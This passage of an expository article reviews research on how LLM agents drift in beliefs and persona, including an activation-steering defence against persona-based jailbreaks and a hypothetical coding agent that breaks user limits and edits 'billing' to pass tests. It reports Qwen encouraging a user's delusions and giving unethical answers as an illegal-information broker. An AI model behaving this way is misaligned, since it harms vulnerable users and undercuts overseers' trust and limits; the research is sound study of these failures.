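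*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that such shifts can spread to related beliefs. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B played a human with a realistic background, and another tried for 30 turns to make one of its beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, the first copy answered a questionnaire that was kept out of its later context. Its commitment grew for both the targeted belief and a related one, while an unrelated belief stayed comparatively stable, so the model was doing more than raising every score or repeating one sentence. But all the measures were self-reports, such as how much money the character would give to a cause, and the study included no reminder or reset.

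### Shifts of persona

A model can also slip out of its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open models in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then averaged the activations when the model answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played roles such as a ghost or a pirate. The difference is a direction, and the position of a reply's activations along it shows how close the model is to its normal assistant character.

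In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. In one such discussion, Qwen 3 32B ended up encouraging a user's delusions. Persona drift therefore doesn't obviously explain the coding agent's edits, although these coding conversations were much shorter than 100 steps of agent work.

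Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If so, the persona is easily lost, but a change of subject should be enough to restore it.

The figures are also consistent with a more lasting change. Messages in therapy-like conversations resemble each other, and so do messages about code. If a model settled into one persona for a whole conversation, the latest message would still predict the model's position because it would show what kind of conversation they were having, but it would poorly predict the small movements from one reply to the next. Sending the same message after different conversations would distinguish between the two explanations.

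One of their case studies is more direct evidence that a persona can fade. A user told Qwen to play a broker of illegal information, and it gave unethical answers. After several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's activations returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although the instruction to play the broker was still in its context and nobody had reset the model or told it to stop.

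Lu and colleagues also prevented drift by changing the activations directly. At selected layers of the model, they applied

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the assistant direction (with length 1) and τ is the lowest position they allow. If τ is 5 and a reply's position is 3, the formula moves it up by 2. If the position is 7, nothing changes. This cut harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safety training by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. The method leaves the user's messages as they are, so it could help show whether an internal shift causes the behaviour. But the researchers applied it from the start of each conversation, so the results show that it can prevent drift, not that it can reverse it.

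### What counts as a preference

Whether any of these shifts is a change of preference depends partly on what "preference" means. On one view, a preference is tied to stable choices across contexts. A reader of the article by Imas and colleagues argued along these lines that the models had adopted a persona rather than drifted in their preferences, because they had recognized the pattern of a frustrated worker and completed it. The researchers partly agree, putting "preferences" in quotation marks and saying that the agents are role-playing in a sense.

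Qwen's case supports this view, since it would be strange to say that the model came to prefer crime and then lost the preference when the user asked a few practical questions. But the view is awkward for research on drift. A model's overall pattern of choices across contexts doesn't change while its weights are fixed, so on this view its preferences can't change during a task, whatever an experiment finds.

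On the other view, an agent's preference is whatever state currently guides its actions. Geng and colleagues treat beliefs similarly, measuring them by what a model says and does with its present context. Imas and colleagues make the practical case for this view by pointing out that an agent that decides insurance claims could treat people differently because of a persona, even if the persona isn't "real". Likewise, the user of the coding agent mainly needs to know what it will do next.

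Taken literally, though, this view attributes preferences too readily. A model that follows the instruction "talk like a pirate" would have acquired a pirate's preferences. It is also unclear whether words or actions count when the two differ. After the debates described earlier, for instance, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choices of action more often than its stated positions.

A reasonable compromise is to call a shift a change of preference if it affects several kinds of choice and persists after a plain reminder. For the coding agent, an experimenter could copy the run at step 100 and give the copy other situations where passing a test conflicts with a limit, such as a ban on installing new software. If it breaks those limits too, and a copy from step 1 does not, the agent's priorities may have shifted more generally. If it respects the other limits but keeps editing "billing", it has probably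 picked up a narrower habit or a wrong idea of what the user allows.

A full reset undoes everything the task changed, so by this standard, surviving a reset is the wrong test for a change of preference that arises during a task.
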